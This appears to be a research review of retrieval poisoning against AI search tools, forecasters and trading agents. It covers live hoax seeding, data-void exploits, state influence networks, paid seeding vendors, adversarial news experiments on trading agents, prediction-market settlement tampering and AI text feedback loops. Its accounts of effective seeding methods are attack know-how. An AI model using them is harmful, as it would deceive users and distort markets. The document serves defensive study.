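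Forecasters face the same imbalance, because real evidence about the future is nearly always indirect. An analyst has to infer Norvane's chance of bankruptcy from its debts, bookings and fuel costs, while someone planting a post can just claim that the airline is about to file for bankruptcy.

### From recommendations to probabilities

The main mechanisms should carry over to probability forecasts. Like a research agent, a forecaster that searches the open web sends many queries to the same search engines, so it will probably retrieve popular pages repeatedly. This repetition could do more harm in forecasting, because users often ask several related questions. If one altered thread informs forecasts of Norvane's bankruptcy, route cuts and share price, it can push all three in the same direction, and someone who compares them may mistake their consistency for confirmation.

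The 51% chance that a report mentions a product can't be used to estimate how far the added text would move a forecaster's probability. In Co-STORM, one agent has to cite the text only once for it to enter the shared notes from which the system writes its report. But a forecaster that averages ten separate probabilities dilutes the effect of text that only one agent has read.

Exposure will also differ between forecasters. One that searches only news services, like the 2024 pipeline, would rarely see a forum thread, while xAI's system searches posts on X. Forecasting questions depend on recent events, so old threads of the kind that dominate searches for antivirus advice may be of little use for a question about next month's election. Regularly updated pages, such as a Wikipedia article on that election, seem more likely to recur in search results.

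None of these studies measured how often user-generated pages recur across real forecasting questions, or how much an added post changes a forecast probability. Measuring that change would require a placebo. The product tests did not need one because no report named an invented product by chance.

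## Planted stories on the live web

Most of the tests on research agents used intercepted or prearranged search results, so they could not show whether a search tool would find a planted page on its own. Journalists, marketers and researchers have tested this by publishing harmless falsehoods on the open web. Governments and companies have also run campaigns there for their own ends. The planted claims spread most easily on subjects that few other pages covered.

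### Hot dogs, a fake disease and an invented brand

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the article cited the results of an invented contest in South Dakota and that his site has little traffic. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by the next day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the article's claim that he was a hot dog eating champion. Germain wrote that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was not tricked.

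Lily Ray, a search consultant, got a similar result with a subject closer to news. She invented an update to Google's search algorithm and described it in a few AI-generated posts. Bernstein (2026) reports that AI Overviews and Perplexity repeated the fake update as fact within 24 hours.

Almira Osmanović Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students where language models get their information, as she says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. In early 2024 she uploaded two fake papers about it to a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review, and within weeks chatbots were describing the disease as real. The papers contained obvious signs of a hoax, such as absurd funding sources, but some scientists cited them anyway, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Three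 researchers in India did so in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their article, as *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports. Until the retraction, a search could return a journal article that seemed to confirm the preprints. The preprints were also online long enough for developers to collect them as training data, so later answers about bixonimania may have come from training rather than a search.

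The software company Ahrefs tested how AI models respond when a planted story contradicts an official source. It invented a brand, gave it a website with an FAQ, and published a fake investigation of the brand on the blogging site Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all favored the Medium article over the brand's own site and repeated the article's false details about the founder and the company's location, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Another model repeated none of the false claims, but it never used the official site either. An AI forecaster might therefore rely on a false report that the fictional airline Norvane missed a lease payment, even if Norvane denied it.

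Criminals may have used the same method. The FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

Cases like these show that planting false claims can work, but not how often it does, because people seldom write about a false claim that no chatbot repeated. Two studies from October 2026 also counted the failed attempts.

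### A made-up concept on ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search tools, four that mainly serve the English-language web and six that mainly serve the Chinese-language web. They wrote articles on three topics: an invented technical concept, an opinion in a technology debate and an invented product. In April 2026 they posted each article on nine public platforms that the tools often cite, such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese site Zhihu. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, that had not appeared online before. The researchers then questioned every tool daily for a week and counted how many answers cited an article and how many repeated a marker.

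Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept within the week, including all four English-web tools. The table shows how those four answered questions about the concept, starting on the day each first cited an article.

| Tool | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |

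Citations overstate how much the articles influenced the answers. Perplexity cited them in more than a third of its answers but never repeated a marker. The percentages also leave out the days before a tool found any of the articles. Across all tools, all three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

The other two topics did much worse. Only three tools cited the opinion articles, and Perplexity was the only English-web tool among them. Three Chinese tools cited the product articles, and no English-web tool did. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, says the other topics mostly failed. But Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment, with three posts on each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one tool's answers, and the typical topic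 reached five tools. Over the week, 32% of answers cited a post and 29% repeated a marker.

The opinion articles probably did poorly because they had to compete with a large existing debate. The product's poor results are harder to explain, because nobody had written about it before. The reason may be that the questions asked what to buy and how products compare, which many genuine pages cover. If so, inventing a name is not enough, and the question must also be one that few pages address. Liu and colleagues could not confirm this, because the topics differed in several ways at once.

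The choice of website mattered a great deal. In a separate test on five little-known travel destinations, an article on a platform that the tools often cite always appeared before a matching article on one they rarely cite. The rarely cited platforms needed at least 20 posts to get any response. On the researchers' own WordPress site, even 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles on the first three topics after 11 days, but the Chinese tool Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later. A search tool may keep its own copy of an article, so a publisher who retracts a false story cannot assume that forecasters will stop reading it.

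### One page on each of 56 thinly covered subjects

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless subjects of this kind and published one web page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a skeptical version of a question about each subject.

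The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. The site that hosted the page made the largest difference:

| Host site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This may explain why Germain's personal site worked and Liu and colleagues' WordPress site did not. A site with few readers can still be established in search engines. But for ChatGPT, established sites did no better than new ones that the researchers had submitted to Google.

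The type of claim also mattered. The most successful pages attached an invented detail to a real recent event, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Their odds of appearing were 3.6 times the average. Conspiracy theories had the lowest odds, at 0.3 times the average, perhaps because questions about them make models more cautious. Adding the features that marketers recommend for attracting AI citations made no detectable difference.

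Skeptical questions helped only a little. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to them, compared with 31% for neutral questions and 34% for excited ones. Only 27% of the answers that used the page's content included a warning or expressed doubt.

The study supports the idea that thin coverage makes stories easy to plant, but it does not measure how much coverage matters, because nearly all the subjects were thinly covered. The one exception was a nonsensical claim about a nail company attached to the heavily reported Epstein files. The claim appeared in one of nine answers. That fits the idea, but a single subject is very weak evidence. Subjects also varied a good deal in ways the study did not explain.

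### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In 2024 Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, linked it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspect they are meant for search engines and AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who produces propaganda for Russia, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. This is the most direct statement of such an aim, but Dougan is not known to run the network, so the evidence of its intent is circumstantial.

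In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, wording the question for each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading way, and as someone trying to produce disinformation would. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the network had influenced the chatbots.

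Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning. They attributed these references to data voids, not to the volume of material the network had published.

The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots cited the network (12% and 8%) than on how often they repeated falsehoods (33% and 5%). NewsGuard's choice of questions probably explains part of the larger gap. Every question concerned a claim the network had promoted, and a third of the prompts openly sought disinformation, so the 33% is a rate for difficult questions rather than ordinary use. It also overstates how many false answers can be traced to the network, since about 150 answers repeated a false claim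 but only 56 linked to the network. At least 90 or so false answers therefore had no such link, and those chatbots may have found the claim elsewhere, learned it in training or accepted what the prompt said.

Later that year the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. The share again depended heavily on the wording, rising from roughly a tenth for neutral questions to a quarter for those designed to elicit disinformation. The audit also counted official state media, so its rate can't be compared directly with the other two.

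None of these audits could compare the chatbots' answers with those they would have given without the network, so none can establish the cause. The two explanations are also compatible, since a gap in coverage misleads a chatbot only if somebody has filled it with something false. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), NewsGuard's own McKenzie Sadeghi makes a similar point about gaps. The remaining dispute is whether publishing on a huge scale adds much. The live tests suggest that it adds little on any one subject. A single page was often enough for Guerra and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues got about five times as many citations from 20 articles on one invented topic as from one article on another. But a network that publishes millions of articles is more likely to have a page ready wherever a gap appears.

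### The Hanover Institute

The American advertising firm Piro runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy and Israel pays for it, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The institute looks like an American think tank that studies Israel and the Palestinians. Common Dreams reports that Piro has received $900,000 through the public relations group Havas. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* counted 124 reports on the site between 6 and 14 August 2026. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that none of the reports has a byline and many have questions as titles.

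The evidence of intent is stronger than for the Pravda network. The Guardian quotes a contract that requires a firm working on the same campaign to publish websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". That firm is not Piro, so the contract shows the wider campaign's purpose but is only indirect evidence of the institute's.

How much the institute has changed AI answers is unknown. If planting works because coverage is thin, it should have little effect on broad questions about Gaza, which thousands of other pages address. The Hanover Institute's own *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) supports this, reporting that ChatGPT rejected the Rothschild banking conspiracy theory in response to all 20 questions the institute asked about it. A narrow question, such as how one lobbying group reports its spending, leaves more room for influence.

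The site's dates could also mislead forecasters that select articles by date. The Rothschild report is dated 7 July and Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is dated 25 June, though both also show an update on 6 August, the day the institute started publishing, according to Common Dreams. A system that trusted the earlier dates would treat the reports as weeks older than they were. Lu and Zhang avoid this mistake by using crawl dates.

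In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted a similar front, the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), the users wrote social media posts for the institute, which published research under the names of academics who had not written it. The ban shows how easily a language model can help promote a false research body, but it is little evidence of whether AI search tools treated the institute as a reliable source.

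### Seeding for sale in China

Companies that promise to get a client's message into AI answers call their service generative engine optimization. Much of this work is ordinary marketing, but some firms also publish the client's material across many platforms. This trade drew public attention in China in March 2026. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, eight of them in the Chinese market, that advertised prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Some claimed to have hundreds of clients, but nobody has checked this.

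The researchers then bought the service themselves. They invented a medical imaging technique, posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication, and paid a Chinese vendor $14. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

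The intent and the effect are both clear here, but the evidence comes from one purchase, one invented topic and one search tool. The vendor acted for money, and there is no sign that it checked whether the technique existed. Its accounts had already posted about unrelated businesses, so a search company that looked only for brand-new accounts would have missed them.

### Google's spam policy

In March 2025 Google defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". In May 2026 it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. Google wrote in its *Latest documentation updates* that it made the edit to clarify that the policies cover all of Google Search. Google says sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

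A spokesperson told Germain that the edit was "a clarification, not any change in approach". Germain was not persuaded, and in *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026) he points out that Google had described its AI efforts against spam in 2025, almost a year before his hot dog article fooled its tools. Both accounts can be true, because the rule may already have covered such pages without Google catching them.

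The policy offers forecasters only limited protection. It applies to Google Search, so a system that uses another search index or a news database doesn't benefit directly. Google enforces it with automated systems and human reviewers, but they might not act until after a forecaster has read the page. Planted claims reached AI answers within an hour in one test and within a day in two others. The part of the policy on misuse of a site's reputation explicitly allows forums and press-release services to host other people's content, though Google can still act against individual posts it finds.

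Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies behind all ten tools. The companies behind six of them, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, replied that they would consider the recommendations.

### Which forecasting questions are thinly covered

Liu and colleagues kept finance, politics and health out of their tests to avoid harm, so the live evidence applies to forecasting only by analogy. The analogy is closest for questions about obscure subjects, such as a small company, a local election or a minor regulation. If Norvane is a regional airline that two trade journals occasionally mention, one more article is a large share of what a forecaster can find. A question about the Federal Reserve's next decision is at the other extreme, because it has an official source and thousands of news reports.

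Questions about recent events are also exposed to planted stories, even when the event is famous. In the first hours after an accident or a resignation, many people search for details that nobody has reported yet. Guerra and colleagues had the most success with invented details about recent events, and forecasting questions are often about such events.

A question that many pages cover can also contain sub-questions that few pages cover. Many pages may discuss Norvane's finances while none discusses whether it paid its aircraft lease in May. A false report of a missed payment would have little competition in a search about the lease, and the forecaster would then use it to answer the main question. On Zhang and Stadie's price questions, by contrast, genuine reports usually crowded out the planted article.

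Journalists also do not normally report that something has not happened. Tether is a large and much-discussed company, but no one has reason to publish an article saying it has not filed for bankruptcy until someone invents a filing. When a false report first appears, there is therefore nothing that directly contradicts it, however famous its subject. Genuine coverage can still push the report down the search results, and a denial may follow, but until then a forecaster's only warning is the lack of coverage elsewhere.

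Forecasting platforms and prediction markets may make planting easier, because they publish their questions in full, often months before the outcome. An attacker can read the exact names and terms that a forecaster will probably search for, and write a page to match. When Guerra and colleagues added more of a planted page's vocabulary to their neutral questions, the page appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. They had to assume that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the invented subject. An attacker who targets a public forecasting question doesn't need to persuade anyone to ask it, because forecasters are already trying to answer it.

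## False news aimed at trading agents and prediction markets

Most of the campaigns on the live web tried to change what people believe or buy. Someone who holds a financial position has a more direct motive, because a false report only has to move the price until that person closes the position. In an example from University of Colorado Boulder (2025), people bet that the share price of the American company Farmland Partners would fall, then published a fake report. AI systems that trade on news offer another way to profit, because a false story might change their orders even if no human trader believes it.

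### Market hoaxes before language models

On 14 May 2015 a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared on the public filing system of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Avon's shares rose 20%. According to the SEC (2015), a Bulgarian trader with a large, loss-making position tied to the share price then sold almost half of it, for an excess profit of about $5,000. The false offer was easy to file, but the sales could be traced, and within three weeks a court had frozen two accounts holding about $2 million. The SEC (2020) reported that two trading companies had agreed to pay $1 million in penalties without admitting the allegations, and that a court had ordered the trader to pay $470,000.

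The price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin made a larger jump on 13 September 2021, after the press-release service GlobeNewswire distributed a fake announcement of a partnership with Walmart. It rose from $173.77 to $230.72 in about half an hour and lost most of that gain in the next 37 minutes, as Morris (2021) reported in *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn't plan to start accepting Litecoin*. Walmart (2021) denied any relationship with Litecoin, and GlobeNewswire told readers to disregard the release. Litecoin's own Twitter account had briefly repeated the story, which gave anyone checking it an apparent second source.

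False stories about small companies can distort prices for much longer. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, found that articles on investment websites, later exposed as fraudulent by an SEC investigation, raised both share prices and trading by private investors. An earlier version, *Fake News* (2019), covers 171 paid-for articles about 47 companies. Large companies' prices did not move, but among the smallest tenth of companies, prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, then lost the whole gain over the course of a year.

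*Does Fake News Move the Stock Market?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018) describes another study of promotional articles that led to SEC action, which found that the articles attracted readers but caused no discernible rise in share prices. The two results may be compatible, because an average across all companies, or over a few days, could miss a slow rise in the share prices of the smallest companies.

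### Experiments on AI traders

Private investors can now let AI agents trade for them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, note that the broker Robinhood lets customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. In several experiments, researchers have fed such systems false or altered news. The experiments used recorded market prices, so they measure the effect on the systems' decisions and returns but not on prices.

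For *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built a system that trades ten large American stocks using a price forecast and a language model's rating of each headline as good or bad news. The system earned 19.2% over 14 months with genuine headlines. They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways a human reader would not see, and repeated the test for every stock and every day with news.

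In one version, the alteration stopped the system from recognizing which company a headline was about. This lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 17.7 points to a gain of 4.6. In the other version, hidden text made the news look bad, which lowered the return by 3.2 points on average.

These losses are large for a change to one day's news about one stock. Rizvani and colleagues explain that changing one trade alters how the system uses its money afterward. The first alteration made some news disappear but added no false claim, so the result is mainly evidence that the system was very sensitive to small disturbances. An attacker would also need to control the headline, for example as a dishonest editor, and would gain from the victim's loss only by holding a suitable position.

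Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each to trade about 100 stocks, using recorded prices from one October. The adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and searches, earned 7.8% without added news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with coordinated fake stories about crises and breakthroughs. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8% with the fake stories, with much smaller swings. The fake stories still influenced this agent's decisions, so Yan and colleagues attribute its steadier results to the limits its design placed on its trades. It had 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the adaptive agent.

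A single month is too short to say how much of the adaptive agent's lower return came from the fake news. With genuine news, the agent at one point put 80% of its portfolio into a single stock, so one lucky or unlucky choice could have decided the result.

### False items read and decisions changed

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin, over 60 days in March and April 2023. The researchers' software added altered versions of genuine news to the agent's archive every day and learned from the agent's behavior which alterations worked. The table compares this software with three more general methods of writing misleading text.

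| Method | False share of the news the agent retrieved | Decisions changed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 (27%) |
| AutoRedTeamer | 44% | 13 (22%) |
| Pliny | 35% | 10 (17%) |
| LIFE | 73% | 9 (15%) |

Under AutoRedTrader's attack, 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false, yet 44 of its 60 decisions stayed the same. LIFE exposed the agent to even more false text but changed the fewest decisions. At least for this agent, then, the amount of false text it saw was a poor predictor of how many decisions changed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading research, incorrectly describes the 69% as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision.

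Part of the gap comes from how the effect was measured. A choice between buying, selling and holding does not show small changes of opinion, and a false report cannot change a decision that it already supports. Zhang and Stadie's much higher reversal rates count only forecasts that the article opposed. The false items were also small edits to real news, not dramatic inventions like the $2.5 billion Disney fine.

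Even the 16 changed decisions may overstate what an outsider could achieve. Some might have changed between two runs even without an attack, and part of AutoRedTrader alters the agent's own instructions, which someone who only publishes articles could not do. Without that part, AutoRedTrader changed 14 decisions. The attacks did not consistently reduce profit. The agent earned 23.5% on genuine news, 22.3% under AutoRedTrader's attack, and between 40% and 53% under the other three attacks.

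When Liu, Yu and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of recent price patterns to compare with the news, AutoRedTrader changed 11 decisions instead of 16. This check could mislead the agent when the news is true, because a real surprise also conflicts with recent prices.

Wang and Saxena tested a simple trading agent on 15 American stocks by putting short reports of invented events directly into the news it read. These reports changed 62% of its decisions on average. Commands to the agent changed only 14%, in line with the weak effect of hidden instructions on research agents. The 62% includes changes in the number of shares as well as in the choice to buy or sell, and it applies only if the agent has found the report.

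The agent's existing plan strongly affected the results. Fake market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy. An attacker who does not know the agent's plan would therefore struggle to predict the result. Wang and Saxena suggest that an attacker could bet against a stock, publish bad news and profit after the agent sells. But their agent had only $20,000 to spend, far too little to move a large company's stock price. The scheme would need many agents to react together, or a stock that few people trade.

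### Forecasts, prices and settlement

Misleading a forecast on a prediction market earns nothing unless somebody trades on that forecast. Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles changed forecasts on market questions but did not affect the markets. To move a price, a false report must persuade people or trading programs to buy or sell. Allyn (2026) reports in *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* that a fake poll drew attention to this danger before the 2026 American midterm elections, though it may have been a stunt rather than an attempt to rig the markets.

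Tampering with settlement means changing the source that decides who gets paid, and most documented cases are of this kind. In November 2025, traders were betting on Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15?*, a market about a town in Ukraine. Under its rules, the answer was yes if a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, showed any part of a certain intersection in red by the deadline. If Russia later lost control, the answer would still be yes.

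The Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance that had not happened, a Polymarket market paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an unauthorized edit on the night of 15 November but does not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that traders had put $1.3 million into the market and that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website three days later. The false edit and the payout are well documented, but nobody has publicly proved that the editor acted for money.

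A suspected case of tampering in France involved a temperature sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport, which Polymarket reportedly used as its only source to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. On 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different figures, and one user made almost €30,000, according to Euronews (2026). After another jump on 15 April, a trader made a profit of $21,398 from $119, NPR (2026) reports. The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and the French weather service filed a complaint about tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

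Traders can also distort a settlement source without falsifying anything. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. In some periods, large orders on a Bitcoin exchange pushed the price just before the contract closed, and the price partly reversed afterward. The researchers identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in those periods over two months, although they inferred manipulation from trading patterns and profits, not from direct evidence of intent. The pattern largely disappeared after Polymarket began settling on the average price over 60 seconds.

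An AI forecaster could have judged the fighting in Myrnohrad correctly and still lost its bet. Its Brier score would also have been worse, because the score uses the official result. Reading more or better news would not have helped unless the forecaster had considered whether someone might tamper with the map.

Fabricated news could affect both forecasts and settlement if language models start to decide results. Polymarket currently accepts a proposed result unless someone challenges it, in which case holders of a digital token vote (*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, 2025). Developers are already testing models that settle questions. One system settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If the forecaster and the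 settlement model searched the same news, one planted article could mislead both.

None of the public accounts of these cases mentions an AI forecaster, and there is no publicly known, confirmed case of someone profiting by misleading one with false news. Such a case could be hard to recognize. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that only one of the studies it reviewed recorded which inputs a trading agent used for each decision and where each came from. If commercial systems also lack such records, their operators might never connect a bad trade with a planted article.

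### How other traders correct a false price

When false news distorts a price, other traders can profit by correcting it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Norvane goes bankrupt costs 20 cents, which matches the true 20% chance, and a false report of a missed lease payment raises the price to 50 cents. A trader who knows the report is false can buy the opposite contract for 50 cents. That contract is worth 80 cents on average, so the expected profit is 30 cents, and purchases like this push the price of the bankruptcy contract back down.

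Dai and colleagues summarize earlier research, which found that attempts to manipulate prediction markets usually had only brief effects. In one theoretical model, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because the chance to profit from the manipulator's bad bets attracts informed traders.

Prices correct slowly when few people can tell that a report is false or have reason to check. Walmart could deny the Litecoin story almost at once, but the prices of the smallest companies in Kogan and colleagues' study took about a year to fall back. *The ripple effect*, a large statistical study, found that fake news affects stocks more when they are hard to trade, and also when markets are uncertain. Small distortions may also last. If the false report had raised the Norvane contract only to 25 cents, a trader would pay 75 cents for an expected profit of 5 cents, and might wait months to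 collect it.

AI traders could delay the correction further if many of them read the same report and bought while better-informed traders sold. Wang and Saxena warn that a single post could push many portfolios in the same direction, but their experiment measured agents' decisions, not market prices. The false report can also stay in the archive after the price corrects, so a forecaster that relies on news could still retrieve it.

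Tampering with settlement reverses this incentive. A trader who knew the map would show red at the deadline would have made money by buying "yes", whatever was happening in Myrnohrad.

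## When AI answers become sources for later AI answers

Unreliable text can reach a forecaster without anyone planting it. For example, someone may publish an AI system's answer, and the same system may later find that page in a search and treat it as outside evidence. Its new answer may then go online too. The main simulations of this loop, which used general questions rather than forecasting questions, suggest that accuracy can hold steady while the sources become less independent and the answers less varied.

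In 2023 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that search systems built on neural networks tended to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues added AI answers to an archive over ten rounds. Human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 search results, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

The average stayed steady, but the search results changed. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost never did for questions they got wrong. Few answers switched between right and wrong after the early rounds, so most mistakes persisted.

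### Why some search tools rank AI text higher

Later work suggests that the preference for AI text depends on how developers train the retriever, the model that scores how well a passage matches a query. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections of human-written passages and AI rewrites meant to keep the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages labeled as relevant to a query favored the AI versions in all 70 pairings of retriever and collection, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

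The other eight retrievers showed no common pattern. GTE favored AI text in 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favored human text in 12. When Huang and colleagues further trained three of the eight on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labeled passages, all three shifted toward favoring AI text in most collections.

Huang and colleagues think the retrievers learn a shortcut from the labels. Passages labeled as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use more specific words. AI rewrites share both traits, so a retriever that learns to favor those traits also favors AI text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also found that training on MS MARCO creates the preference for AI text, and that training on another set of human-written pages reversed it. But in its experiments, the predictability of a text, a common measure of fluency,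 did not explain which passages the retrievers preferred. Huang and colleagues' data also show only a very weak link between predictability and a passage's score, so the exact cause is unsettled.

None of the 13 retrievers is a commercial web search engine, but a forecaster that searches its own news archive may well use a similar retriever. Its operator would have to test that retriever to learn which kind of text it ranks higher.

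### Machine rewrites crowd out the pages they came from

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured what happens as AI-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, then wrote 20 new pages per question by combining material from randomly selected original pages and adding distinctive keywords, as a content farm might.

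The researchers added one of these pages per question in each of 20 rounds, until AI-written pages made up two-thirds of the pool. After each addition, a ranker chose the ten best pages and a language model answered the question from them. One ranker used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and the other was a language model. In a second test, the added pages were misleading. A model drafted them without the original pages and then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones.

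| Pages added | Ranker | AI share of top ten, when a third of the pool is AI | When half is AI | When two-thirds is AI | Correct answers, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites of web pages | Keyword | 43% | 68% | 81% | 68% → 68% |
| Rewrites of web pages | Language model | 45% | 76% | 80% | 68% → 70% |
| Misleading pages | Keyword | 14% | 24% | 19% | 68% → 66% |
| Misleading pages | Language model | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68% → 68% |

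If the rankers had chosen at random, AI rewrites would have filled half of the top ten when they made up half of the pool, and two-thirds at the end. They filled considerably more than that, which was partly justified by their quality. Another language model judged 67% of the rewrites to be correct, compared with 52% of the original web pages, probably because each rewrite drew on several sources. Their higher accuracy also helps explain why the answers did not get worse.

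By the end, about eight of the ten pages given to the answering model were rewrites of the same ten originals, so the model had less independent evidence. This does little harm when the question has a settled answer that most of the originals contain. It could matter much more in a forecast, where several rewrites of one report can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

The experiment is not a complete loop. GPT-5-nano always worked from the original web pages, never from an earlier AI answer, so a mistake in one rewrite could not pass into the next.

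The language-model ranker kept nearly all the misleading pages out of the top ten. Keyword ranking let in about two per question, but the answering model hardly ever cited them. In Lu and Zhang's forecasting experiment, however, a language model rated fabricated articles as more relevant than genuine news. The results probably differ because MS MARCO's questions are mostly about established facts, which a model can often check against what it learned in training. The misleading pages were also a weak test, since 38% of them still counted as correct.

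### A model that reads its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated the full loop in *RAG Collapse*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering a question with the help of retrieved documents. They started with the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question and had a model write ten separate answers from those pages. The model then expanded one of the answers into an online article without changing its substance. This self-authored source joined or replaced the original pages, and the model answered the question ten more times. They repeated this for 10 to 30 rounds.

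One question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. When the model GPT-5.2 had only the original pages, it gave ten different answers. Some names appeared in all ten, and others in only one or two. After five rounds, every answer listed exactly the same people.

Druck and Smith call this a collapse. For questions that compare named things, a collapse means all ten answers name the same set. For more general questions, it means another model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. They tried three designs, and the table shows the results for one version of GPT-5.2 on 101 comparison questions and 57 general ones.

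| Design | Comparisons: collapsed at start → end | General questions: collapsed at start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-authored articles replace all sources every round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| One self-authored article replaces one source every round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| One article joins the archive every round, and a search picks the sources | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

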